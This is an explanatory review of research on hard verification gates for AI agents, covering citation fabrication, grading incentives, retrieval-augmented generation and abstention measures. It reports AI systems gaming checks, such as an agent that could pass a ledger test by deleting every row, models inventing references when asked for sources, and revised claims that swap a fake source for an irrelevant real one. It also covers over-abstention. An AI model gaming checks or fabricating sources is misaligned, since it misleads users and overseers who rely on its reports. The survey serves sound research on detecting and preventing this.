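# Whether hard verification gates turn fabrication into honest abstention in AI agents

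## What is a hard verification gate, and what would count as honest abstention?

A hard verification gate is a check outside an AI model that stops an unsupported claim from reaching a user or triggering the next step of a task. Developers build gates because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state things for which they have no basis. A language model writes by predicting what is likely to follow the text so far. It can reproduce a real court case from its training data or make up a plausible one, and readers can't tell which is which from the text alone. Made-up output like this is usually called hallucination. Fabrication is a narrower term for stating as fact something the system has no basis for, such as a source that does not exist, a tool result that no tool returned, or a success that nobody checked. Developers hope a gate will make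 the system abstain instead, meaning that it declines to answer or to claim success and states what is missing.

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a proposal for building checks into AI agents, describes an agent as a language model in a control loop. The model receives a goal, calls tools such as a search engine or a command line, reads the results, and continues until it determines that it has finished. In ReAct, the prevailing design, one model picks the strategy, chooses and formats each action, and evaluates whether the result is good enough. No component outside the loop can reject the loop's output.

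Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to give a model evidence. Software searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to the model, which answers from them. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines the parts formally. A question *q* yields a set of passages *R(q)*, the model writes an answer *a*, and another program splits *a* into single claims. The passages may support a claim, refute it, or do neither. If they do neither, the claim is ungrounded, though it may still be true.

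### Prompt rules, advisory checkers and gates

The easiest remedy for fabrication is a prompt rule, such as "cite only the documents supplied", which nothing outside the model enforces. Anthropic warns in *Steering Claude Code* (2026), a guide to its coding agent, that Claude usually follows a written rule but can break it in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it opens contains hostile instructions. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found this weakness in their own product, as they report in *Bounded Loops*, a study of the software that runs agents. One task asked an agent to repair accounts that did not balance. The prompt forbade deleting rows, but the check tested only that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could have passed by deleting every row.

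An advisory checker inspects the output, but the model can ignore the verdict. The same check can be advisory in one system and binding in another. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code user can ask for a test run in the prompt, have a fresh model try to refute the result, or install a script that keeps the agent from ending its turn until the tests pass. Only the script is binding, because the other two options let the agent decide when to stop.

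Afoud and Wu give four conditions that a check must meet before they call it verification:

- Externality: the verdict comes from a component other than the one that produced the output. Ordinary program code qualifies, as does a model call with restricted input, though they prefer a separate model.
- Authority: a controller enforces the verdict, so the model cannot treat it as advice.
- Pairing: each verifier inspects one level of the task (a single step, the assembled plan, the final answer), so a rejection shows where the fault arose and how much work needs redoing.
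- Bounded termination: each level allows a finite number of rejections, and when they run out the system abstains and names the level that failed.

Externality and authority make a check a hard gate. Pairing and bounded termination determine what the system can usefully do after it blocks something, and many working gates lack one or both.

A gate can be more or less external to the agent. Bhardwaj and colleagues also require that the gate never read the agent's account of its own work, since the agent could use that account to sway the result, and that the gate's code sit where the agent cannot edit it. Afoud and Wu concede that their own model judges met the externality condition only nominally, because they ran on the same model as the agent. They use "gate" for rule-based checks and "judge" for a model that answers one question about the output, but either can serve as a hard gate if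 a controller enforces the result. A "guard", in their terms, controls the agent's loop, for instance by refusing to run the same search twice, and does not check correctness. A guard can stop an agent in a way that looks like abstention, and their pilot experiment could not separate the effect of guards from that of gates.

A gate's authority depends on small engineering choices. Claude Code lets users attach scripts, called hooks, to fixed points in the agent's work. According to Anthropic, a hook that exits with code 2 before a tool call blocks the call and returns the reason to the model, while any other error code lets the action proceed. A check that crashes with an ordinary error therefore blocks nothing. Claude Code also overrides a hook that keeps the agent working until its tests pass, ending the turn after eight blocks in a row. This limits retries but does not meet Afoud and Wu's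 fourth condition, because the run can end with the check still failing and no guarantee that the failure is reported. Bhardwaj and colleagues handle broken checks with three verdicts: pass, reject, and incapacity. Incapacity covers only a malformed call or missing reference data. If the agent's own work is absent or empty, the verdict is reject.

### The gate as an algorithm

Most gates on written claims follow the same few steps.

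1. The model writes a draft.
2. A program extracts the claims, each with the source or record it relies on. Sometimes the model supplies this list itself.
3. The gate checks each claim.
4. Claims that meet the check pass.
5. A claim that fails goes back to the model with the reason, if any attempts remain, and the gate checks the new version.
6. The system withholds whatever still fails. It then delivers the rest, or abstains if too little is left.

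Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, built something very close to a hard verification gate for explanations of credit-card recommendations. An optimiser chooses the cards. A language model then writes the explanation and a list of its claims, and program code tests the evidence identifiers, names, numbers and evidence types that each claim declares. Claims that fail go back to the model once, with error messages, and only claims that pass all four tests reach the customer. The weakness is that the code checks only what the model declared, so a figure that appears in the prose but not in the declaration goes unchecked.

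Step 5 is optional, but omitting it changes the system. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish gates that end the run from gates that let the agent try again in *AGENT-RISK*. They also point out that logs from a system that never blocked anything cannot be used to determine what an agent does after a block.

### What a check can establish

"Verified" can mean at least four things, each more demanding than the last: the source exists; its details, such as the author, date and quoted words, match; the source supports the claim; and the claim is true. A database lookup can show whether the source exists, and comparing strings is enough to check most details. Checking support requires reading the source, so a person or a model judge usually does it. Establishing that the claim is true also requires the source itself to be right.

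*A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes between finding a quotation, showing that it supports a value, and showing that the value is true. In its pipeline, a model extracts traits of plants, fish and pets, such as adult size or toxicity, from encyclopedia entries and gives a word-for-word quotation for each value. Code then checks that the quotation appears in the entry. Wang states that a match does not show that the quotation supports the value or that the value is correct. A separate audit of 100 records found such support in all 100. The values could still be false, because another language model wrote the encyclopedia entries, and an accurately quoted value may repeat something that model made up.

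A statement can also be true without being supported. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tested models that gave a definite answer despite a visible gap in their information that could have changed it. Some of those answers were right by luck. A gate that checks support should still block them, so it will sometimes withhold a true statement.

Even the most basic check can fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues shipped a checker meant to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a list of known law reporters, the published series in which court decisions appear, so it could detect only citations to reporters on that list. Given the invented *Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100*, it matched nothing, so it found no invalid citation and passed the document.

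### Withholding a claim and admitting a gap

A gate can succeed either because the system withholds an unsupported claim or because the model itself reports that it could not establish the point. Gupta is clear that VERITYGATE only filters the output, while the model goes on fabricating. The customer gets a shorter explanation with no sign that anything is missing, which prevents a false statement but is not abstention. Afoud and Wu's design does show the user which level failed and what evidence the verifier saw. However, the controller supplies that information, and the model need not have reported any gap itself.

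The difference matters in practice because a filter catches only the kinds of claim it tests, and only at the point where it is installed. A model that has learned to report gaps would also report them where there is no filter, if the behavior carries over.

Wang's pipeline is one of the few that count rejected values separately from those the model left blank. Of 10.8 million candidate values, 53.0% passed. Code rejected 9.5% because the quotation was not in the entry and another 0.1% because the value was outside the permitted vocabulary. The model itself left 37.5% blank. Combining the blanks and rejections would make it look as if the gate had stopped 47% of candidates, when there were about four times as many blanks as rejections. Because the prompt invited the model to leave blanks, they are not evidence that the filters led it to abstain.

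Researchers also disagree about what an admission looks like. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusing to answer and treats it as a spectrum that includes partial cases, such as a model saying it cannot answer and then offering a guess. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) is stricter about hedges and counts "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" as a claim. But it gives a model that skips the part of a question its documents do not cover the same verdict as one that says it lacks the information. That scoring suits a study of unsupported claims, but it cannot measure whether a model admits what it does not know.

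### Outcomes and measures

Afoud and Wu sort every scoreable run into three outcomes: a correct answer, a silent error (a wrong answer with no sign that anything failed) and an abstention. Coverage is the share of runs that produced an answer. Measuring over-abstention, which is declining when a correct answer was available, also requires knowing whether the system should have answered. Wen and colleagues lay this out as a grid.

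| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should answer | $N_1$ | $N_2$ | $N_3$ |
| Should abstain | – | $N_4$ | $N_5$ |

With $N$ for the total, the main measures are:

- coverage: $(N_1+N_2+N_4)/N$
- accuracy when answering: $N_1/(N_1+N_2+N_4)$
- over-abstention rate: $N_3/(N_1+N_2+N_3)$
- effective reliability, the surplus of right answers over wrong ones: $(N_1-N_2-N_4)/N$

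Papers use the same term for different measures. In the survey, "abstention rate" is the share of all questions on which the model abstains, while *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates it only over questions that call for abstention.

A system can raise its accuracy on the questions it answers by declining the difficult ones, which makes this figure the most likely to mislead. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods by their error rate at equal coverage, meaning when they answer the same share of questions. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the option to reject a case to Chow in 1970, and the modern trade-off between risk and coverage to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. A high abstention rate can also mislead. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not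 exist, and the three models that abstained most often also tended to abstain more on real concepts, so some of their apparent ability to tell the two apart may have been general caution.

Evaluating a gate requires two figures, the share of bad claims it lets through and the share of good claims it blocks. Bhardwaj and colleagues observe that a gate that rejects everything scores perfectly on the first.

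### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a model drafts 100 claims, 20 fabricated and 80 sound. The gate blocks 90% of the fabricated claims (18) and mistakenly blocks 5% of the sound ones (4). So 78 claims pass, 2 of them fabricated, and the system withholds 22.

Suppose the 18 blocked fabrications go back to the model and nine of them pass the gate after revision. Whether sending them back helped depends on whether those nine are now sound or only look sound.

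| | Passed | False among them | Share false | Effective reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.60 |
| Block and withhold | 78 | 2 | 2.6% | 0.74 |
| Retry; nine return still false | 87 | 11 | 12.6% | 0.65 |
| Retry; nine return corrected | 87 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.83 |

Both kinds of retry raise the number of passing claims to 87, so an operator who watches only the pass count cannot tell them apart.

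A catch rate of 90% is generous. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) measured an end-of-task verifier on retail tasks that rejected 83 of 137 invalid runs (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). At those rates, about 74 of the 100 hypothetical claims would pass at the first attempt, and about 8 of those (10.7%) would be false. The excellent gate does slightly worse than that when it is followed by bad retries (12.6%), so what happens after a refusal matters as much as the catch rate.

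Retrying does not in itself make accepted results less reliable. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyzes the case in which attempts at a step are independent and the check stays the same. Let $w$ be the chance that an attempt is wrong and accepted, and $\rho$ the chance that the check rejects an attempt. The error rate among accepted results is then $w/(1-\rho)$, however many attempts the system allows. With the invented figures, that is 0.02/0.78, the same 2.6% as before.

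This result can fail in two ways. First, a model that learns why a claim failed can change only the feature that gave it away, for example by replacing a non-existent case with a real but irrelevant one. Second, even if the model doesn't adapt, the formula assumes the same starting point for every claim, and real claims differ. If no true source exists for the 20 fabricated claims, every new attempt at them is another fabrication with a 10% chance of passing. After ten attempts, about 13 of the 20 will have passed, along with all 80 sound claims, so 14% of the delivered claims will be false.

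Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They had models write code repeatedly until it passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a far more thorough set. Problems that took more attempts tended to be harder and more prone to false passes. When they penalized false passes, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computing time.

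Retries also cannot fix errors the gate has already accepted. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) gives a ceiling for processes that end at acceptance. Even a perfect retry cannot raise the success rate above one minus the share of tasks wrongly accepted at the start. The invented gate has already accepted two false claims, so its ceiling is 98%.

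## Why do models invent sources, and does asking for sources make it worse?

A gate has less to catch when the model fabricates less often. The easiest way to try to reduce fabrication is to add a prompt rule asking for sources, which is meant to help the model recognize when it has none. But in most experiments on models that cannot look anything up, asking for sources led them to supply more references, many of them fake.

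### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces made-up answers to both main stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Many facts in that text follow no pattern. For example, a person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them, so a model that hasn't seen the date often enough to learn it has to guess. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. References are similar, since a paper's subject does not determine its authors, year or page numbers.

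The bound applies to a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. A model can avoid it by declining to answer. For example, a program that answers only the questions on a fixed list and says "I don't know" to all others never makes anything up, which is why Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucination is inevitable.

Post-training, the second stage, turns the text imitator into an assistant, and it could also teach the model to decline. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the industry's tests discourage this. Of ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores lower than an abstention, and its expected score is higher if it has any chance of being right. A model that admits uncertainty ranks below an otherwise identical model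 that always guesses, so developers who tune their models to rank higher are training them to guess.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ and declining earns 0. A model that has probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

from answering. That is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

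With $\lambda = 1$ the threshold is 1/2, so answering raises the expected score when the model is more likely right than wrong. With $\lambda = 9$ the threshold is 9/10. If a model has 60% confidence in a citation, the expected score for giving it is 0.6 points under ordinary grading, 0.2 when $\lambda = 1$, and −3 when $\lambda = 9$. The model should give the citation in the first two cases and decline in the third, although its confidence is the same in all three.

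Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions of existing benchmarks. They leave open whether current models would follow it. They also warn that search does not remove the problem, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

The same calculation applies to a gate. If a gate treats "I found no source" as a failure, and an agent whose fabrication is blocked only has to try again, then $\lambda$ is close to zero. Training an agent to pass that gate would reward it for trying an invented source.

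This explains why a model might guess, but not how much guessing the grading causes. Measuring that would require training the same model under different grading rules, and the 2025 paper contains no such experiment. *Nature* published a version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

### Changing only the prompt

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested what a request for citations does. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measurable stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the stand-in is an answer that looks sourced. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis publicly before querying any model, and fixed a set of 900 questions in advance. They cover US federal case law, medicine and a broad range of academic literature, with 100 questions in each field for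 each of three cells:

- Known-real: the source exists and is widely cited.
- Obscure-but-real: the source exists but has only 2 to 49 citations.
- Unanswerable: no such source exists, so any citation offered as the answer is fabricated.

Twelve checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different stages of training, answered every question. All twelve are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. They come from three model families of 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each family has four checkpoints: a base model straight from pretraining, a version fine-tuned on example answers, a version then adjusted toward preferred answers, and the final release.

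Each checkpoint answered each question under four prompts, giving 43,200 answers in total. The first prompt was the question alone. The second asked for at least two academic citations. The third asked the model to say plainly if it was not certain that a source existed, adding that "uncertainty is preferred over a wrong citation". The fourth asked for a thorough answer of at least three paragraphs and didn't mention sources.

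Software extracted the citations and looked them up in scholarly and legal databases. A language model with web search then rechecked those the lookup could not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fake. An answer with no citations counted as clean.

| Share of answers with a fabricated citation | Bare question | Citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
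| Post-trained checkpoints | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Base checkpoints | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |

These are estimates from a statistical model. The raw shares for post-trained checkpoints are 39.5% and 68.9%. The two groups' responses differed by more than 40 points in every field. The same checkpoints answered the same questions under both prompts, so the prompt caused the rise.

The fall among base checkpoints probably doesn't reflect honesty. Base models continue text and often ignore instructions. Only 5.3% of answers from the 13-billion-parameter base model contained any citation, against 76.3% for its final release, and an answer without citations can't contain a fake one. The fall also didn't hold for every base model. Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, where fabrication rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the model was asked for citations.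 Naboulsi does not know why. The rise in post-trained models held up, at 35.2% to 74.9%.

Longer answers have more room for references, but length explains only part of the increase in fabrication when a prompt asks for citations. The fourth prompt tests this by asking for length alone. Post-trained checkpoints fabricated in 45.5% of their answers to it, about 11 points more than with the bare question and 28 points less than with the request for citations.

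The length control does not equalize the number of references, however. Answers averaged 1.48 citations when the prompt asked for them and 0.97 when it asked only for length. That matters because one fake is enough to mark the whole answer as fabricated. If each reference has an independent chance $f$ of being fake, an answer with $n$ references contains at least one fake with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

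*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 models in which the best one fabricated 14% of its references. At that rate, a list of two references would contain at least one fake 26% of the time and a list of ten 78% of the time, even though the model is no less reliable on any single reference. *GhostCite* (2026) supports assuming a constant rate, since it compared requests for 10, 20 and 30 references across 13 models and found no consistent link between the number requested and the share fabricated.

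When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in the fifteen-checkpoint data, the odds ratio comparing post-trained and base checkpoints' responses to the request for sources fell from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no difference. The request itself changes the number of citations, so the adjustment does not cleanly separate the two effects. Still, much of the rise in fabrication seems to come from models citing more, though readers get the fake references either way.

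The exact size of the rise is also uncertain because the pipeline misclassifies some citations. In a hand-check of 150 citations, it caught 78% of the fabricated ones, and 78% of those it called fabricated really were. Naboulsi alone supplied the human labels. Hand-checking also showed that 8 of 20 citations the database lookup had passed as real were fake, so the judge re-examined 6,852 such citations. Without that correction, the rise is smaller but still large, from 31.7% to 57.2%.

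### Did training reward the fakes?

Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on questions about obscure sources. A model that fabricates only because it lacks knowledge should treat obscure and unanswerable questions alike, since it can't produce the right source for either, but one that has learned that fabrication is rewarded should treat them differently.

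The prediction failed. On obscure questions, the fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base checkpoints to 56.7% in the final post-trained releases, but it rose about as steeply on questions with famous sources. The study first found no effect with twelve checkpoints, but this was weak evidence because it had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen checkpoints the chance was 83%, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction.

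The timing of the rise also fits poorly with a simple explanation based on reward. In all three original families, more than half of the rise appeared after fine-tuning on example answers, before any training on preferences. The preference stage then added another 12 to 16 points, and the final stage added almost nothing. Models learn to do what the prompt asks during fine-tuning on examples, so the timing is consistent with a simpler explanation, that models give two citations because the prompt tells them to.

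Naboulsi also tested whether a careless grader would favor the fabricating models. He trained a small preference model on surface features of citations: how many there were, how well they followed a standard format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked. Its training didn't include whether the sources existed. On pairs of answers from a model family not used in training, it scored the final release higher than the base model 85.8% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%, barely above chance.

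So the preference model was rewarding quantity, and how polished a fake reference looked made almost no difference. A reward of this kind could therefore favor fabrication, though the result does not show that any developer trained a model on one.

Naboulsi also looked for traces of fabrication inside one model, Tülu-3 8B. Given one fabricated and one real citation chosen at random, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations picked out the fabricated one 89% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. Naboulsi explicitly does not conclude that the model knows which citations are fake. If the signal holds up in larger models, developers might use it to decide when a model should decline, though Naboulsi did not try to steer the model with it.

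Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Ordinary instruction-following could explain the same results, and telling the two apart would require changing the reward during training. The main study tested only models with 72 billion parameters or fewer, none of them frontier models or closed commercial systems. Its pilot gives a reason not to extrapolate, because on the one small commercial model tested, asking for a longer answer raised fabrication more than asking for citations did.

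### Permission to decline

The third prompt, which told the model that uncertainty was acceptable, cut fabrication in every cell. The table gives raw shares for base and post-trained checkpoints together.

| Cell | Bare question | Citations requested | Uncertainty preferred | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-real | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% | 13.8% |
| Obscure-but-real | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% | 30.3% |
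| Unanswerable | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% | 68.1% |

Perhaps most surprisingly, fabrication nearly tripled on questions whose source is famous (the known-real row). This may be because the prompt required at least two citations, so a model that could cite the right source still had to find a second.

Permission to be uncertain also halved the share of answers that cited anything, from 67.7% to 31.9%. Fabrication fell by about two-thirds, more than the half expected if the models had dropped citations at random. Among answers that cited something, the share with a fake fell from roughly half to about 35%, so the prompt led models to drop fake references more often than real ones.

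It is much less clear whether the models admitted to having no source. Naboulsi reports an overall "abstention rate" of 41%, but this is the share of scored answers that contain no citation, so a confident answer that cites nothing counts the same as one that states that no source could be found. Elsewhere Naboulsi describes abstention in these models as near zero, which suggests that many answers avoided fabrication just by leaving references out. A drafting experiment with planted gaps in the evidence is a more direct test of whether a writer reports what is missing. Naboulsi's third prompt also replaced the request for citations instead of adding to it, so the experiment cannot show what a model does when told both to give two sources and to admit if it has none.

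*Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compared two prompts that asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model running without search, for DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to articles. One prompt required exactly three DOIs and forbade hedging. The other allowed up to three, or none if the model stated its uncertainty. Each prompt ran on 20 items at each of two reasoning settings.

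Under the rigid prompt, the model gave exactly three DOIs in 35% of answers at medium reasoning and 25% at high. In many answers it hedged anyway, and in many it gave no DOI. Under the lenient prompt, it gave no DOI and said it was uncertain in about 75% of answers. Ahmed and colleagues call this "systematic avoidance" and regard it as a way of gaming the rules. That seems harsh, because a model that cannot look up a DOI and does not remember one ought to say so. It would be over-abstention only if the model could have produced a correct DOI, which the study did not test.

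The scoring counted DOIs and hedges without looking the DOIs up, so we don't know how many of the compliant lists were real. The study is better evidence that this model can decline and does so readily when the prompt allows it. The wording of the incentive also mattered on arithmetic problems, where the model gave eight confident wrong answers when the prompt praised confidence and four when it praised caution. These numbers are small, but the difference is in the direction Kalai and colleagues' threshold would predict.

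### References that meet every requirement except existence

Real requests for sources usually come with conditions, such as a range of years or a minimum number. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) tested how such conditions affect four models without search. The models answered 144 research questions under five prompts and produced 17,443 references. The baseline prompt asked for five references. One variant restricted the publication years, another asked for a literature survey with eight references, and a third told the model not to claim access to its training documents. The fifth prompt combined all three constraints.

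A program then searched two scholarly databases for each reference and scored the best match on title, authors, year and venue, with title counting for 60%. A reference counted as existing if its match scored 0.85 or more. The table shows the share that passed.

| Model | Baseline | Restricted years | Survey | All constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
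| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

Restricting the publication years did more damage than any other single constraint, yet the references remained well formed, and at most 2.6% of them broke the date rule. The models could always write a year inside the window, whether or not they knew a paper from that year. Even under all the constraints together, they still produced between 7.4 and 8.0 references per question when asked for eight.

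Two details weaken the case for a general rule that pressure causes fabrication. The date windows all ended in 2025 and typically covered five years, so they steered the models toward recent literature, which they had seen least, and missing knowledge could account for most of the drop. Claude Sonnet also did better on the survey prompt than at baseline, perhaps because a broad request let it draw on well-known papers. The instruction about training documents had little effect on any model.

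Some of the references that failed the check were real. The program put 36% to 61% of references in an "unresolved" category between existing and fabricated. Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear.

All of those prompts asked for references, so the study has no condition without a request. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, included one in an audit of ten commercial models. When the prompt asked about a topic without requesting sources, none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. (Naboulsi's bare questions drew citations anyway, presumably because they were about particular sources.) When Naser asked for references, the share that could not be confirmed in databases ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than the older Haiku 3.5. Every model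 did 12 to 24 percentage points worse when asked for "recent" work than for "seminal" work.

Naser concludes that prompts induce the fabrication. For references this is nearly true by definition, since a response without references cannot contain a fake one. But Naser did not check the facts in the uncited responses, which could be just as unfounded. Not asking for references removes the invented source but may leave the unsupported claim, with less for a reader or a gate to check.

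When nothing checks the sources, asking for them controls only the number of references, their format and their dates, which a model can supply without having any sources. Whether the references exist still depends on what the model memorized. A gate that tested only number, format and date would have passed most of the references that Zhao, Tang and Qian could not verify. If developers trained a model against such a gate, they would reward the same thing that Naboulsi's preference model did, which favored whichever answer cited more.

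## Does answering from retrieved documents make a system decline when the documents are silent?

The models in the previous section had to produce references from memory. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model real documents to cite, so it has less need to invent references. The system can also justify abstaining by reporting that the search found no answer. Models often decline when the retrieved passages plainly lack an answer, but much less often when a passage only appears to contain one.

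### What retrieval does and does not enforce

A basic RAG system works in four steps.

1. Search: software compares the question with the passages in a collection, by shared words, by similarity of meaning, or by both. To compare meanings, it turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts about similar things.
2. Ranking: the software sorts the passages by score and keeps the best few.
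3. Insertion: it pastes those passages into the prompt along with the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them alone.
4. Generation: the model writes an answer by predicting text, as it does for any other prompt.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a test of legal research tools, illustrates the benefit of RAG with a question about the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*. A model without documents may have to guess the year of an obscure case, but with RAG it only has to copy the date from the case record that the search finds.

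None of the four steps forces the system to decline. Unless developers set a minimum score, the search returns its top-ranked passages even when the collection holds nothing useful. A passage can also score well without answering the question, because the score measures how closely the two resemble each other. The instruction in step 3 is only a prompt rule, so the model can still answer from its training, misread a passage, or combine two unrelated passages.

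RAG therefore changes what a model is likely to write, but the model can still make claims that the documents don't support. To restrict answers to what the documents support, developers would have to add a check that either stops the process before generation when the passages are inadequate or compares the answer with the passages afterwards.

### More documents, fewer abstentions

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, asked whether RAG systems go wrong because the search fails or because models misuse what it finds. To separate the two causes, they needed to label each question by whether its retrieved passages gave sufficient context. They call a context sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas.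 It becomes sufficient if the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

The definition doesn't require $A'$ to be true, so a program can apply it without an answer key. But a passage containing a false answer also counts as sufficient.

Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Joren and colleagues then used the model to label about 1,450 questions from three benchmarks. On Musique, where each question requires combining several facts, 55.4% of questions lacked sufficient context.

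Adding documents raised accuracy overall, but it also made models abstain less.

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this fall is desirable, since documents make more questions answerable. More worryingly, when the context was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required several facts. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context at all may make a model more confident, though they did not test this explanation. Models also gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient, so better search alone would not have fixed the problem.

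A gate that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would have blocked many correct answers, because the leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time in such cases. Some of those answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, some came from the model's memory, and some combined partial information in the passages with what the model could supply itself. For example, one question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages described *Letterland* as a video game and named Walt Disney as a voice of Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.

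Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate that its answer was right. A simple statistical model used both to predict which answers were wrong, and the system abstained when the predicted risk exceeded a threshold chosen by the operator. With this method, the share of given answers that were correct rose by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, though the sufficiency label added nothing for one model on Musique. Training models to say "I don't know" worked less well, as they still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

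The models in this study are now more than two years old. The study is still useful, mainly for its method, which shows how often a system abstained and whether it abstained on the right questions.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Since a false passage can count as sufficient context, the sufficiency label cannot show how models handle one. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this directly in August 2026. The study used three small open-weight models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters: Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It took 500 questions from each of two benchmarks, Natural Questions, which mostly asks for single facts, and HotpotQA, which often requires combining two. Each question came with five passages, in up to four versions:

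- Supportive: every passage is one that the benchmark links to the answer, with repeats to fill the five places.
- Degraded: three places hold such passages, and two hold passages that ranked highly in the search but lack the answer.
- Missing: all five passages ranked highly but lack the answer.
- Misleading: one passage supports a wrong answer, and the other four lack any answer.

A program made each misleading passage by replacing the correct answer with another of the same type. For a question about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the original passage names Tami Lynn, and the edited one names Anne Archer but keeps Lynn's year and place of birth. The program could make a clean swap for 532 of the 1,000 questions. Setiawan counted any answer to the missing or misleading version as a failure, even if the model gave the right answer from memory.

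In every case the model had to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain", so it always had an explicit way to decline. Setiawan compared five policies:

- No guidance: the prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages.
- Told to abstain: the prompt adds that the model should abstain if the passages lack enough information.
- Reason first: the prompt also asks the model to reason step by step about whether the information is enough.
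- Compare answers: software asks the model the same question again without any passages. If the model is at least 50% confident in this second answer and it conflicts with the first, the software abstains.
- Check for contradiction: software again obtains an answer from memory, and a separate language model compares it with each passage. If any passage contradicts a confident answer from memory, the software abstains.

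The first three policies are prompt rules, and the last two are hard gates because software can override the model's decision to answer. These gates are only partly external, however, since their evidence comes from the same model's memory.

The table gives averages over the three models and two benchmarks. The last column covers only the questions that each model answered correctly from supportive passages under the "told to abstain" policy, and shows how many of them the system declined under each policy. The value for "told to abstain" is therefore zero by definition.

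| Policy | Answered, missing | Answered, misleading | Answered, supportive | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | about 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Told to abstain | under 1% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Reason first | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Compare answers | under 1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Check for contradiction | under 1% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

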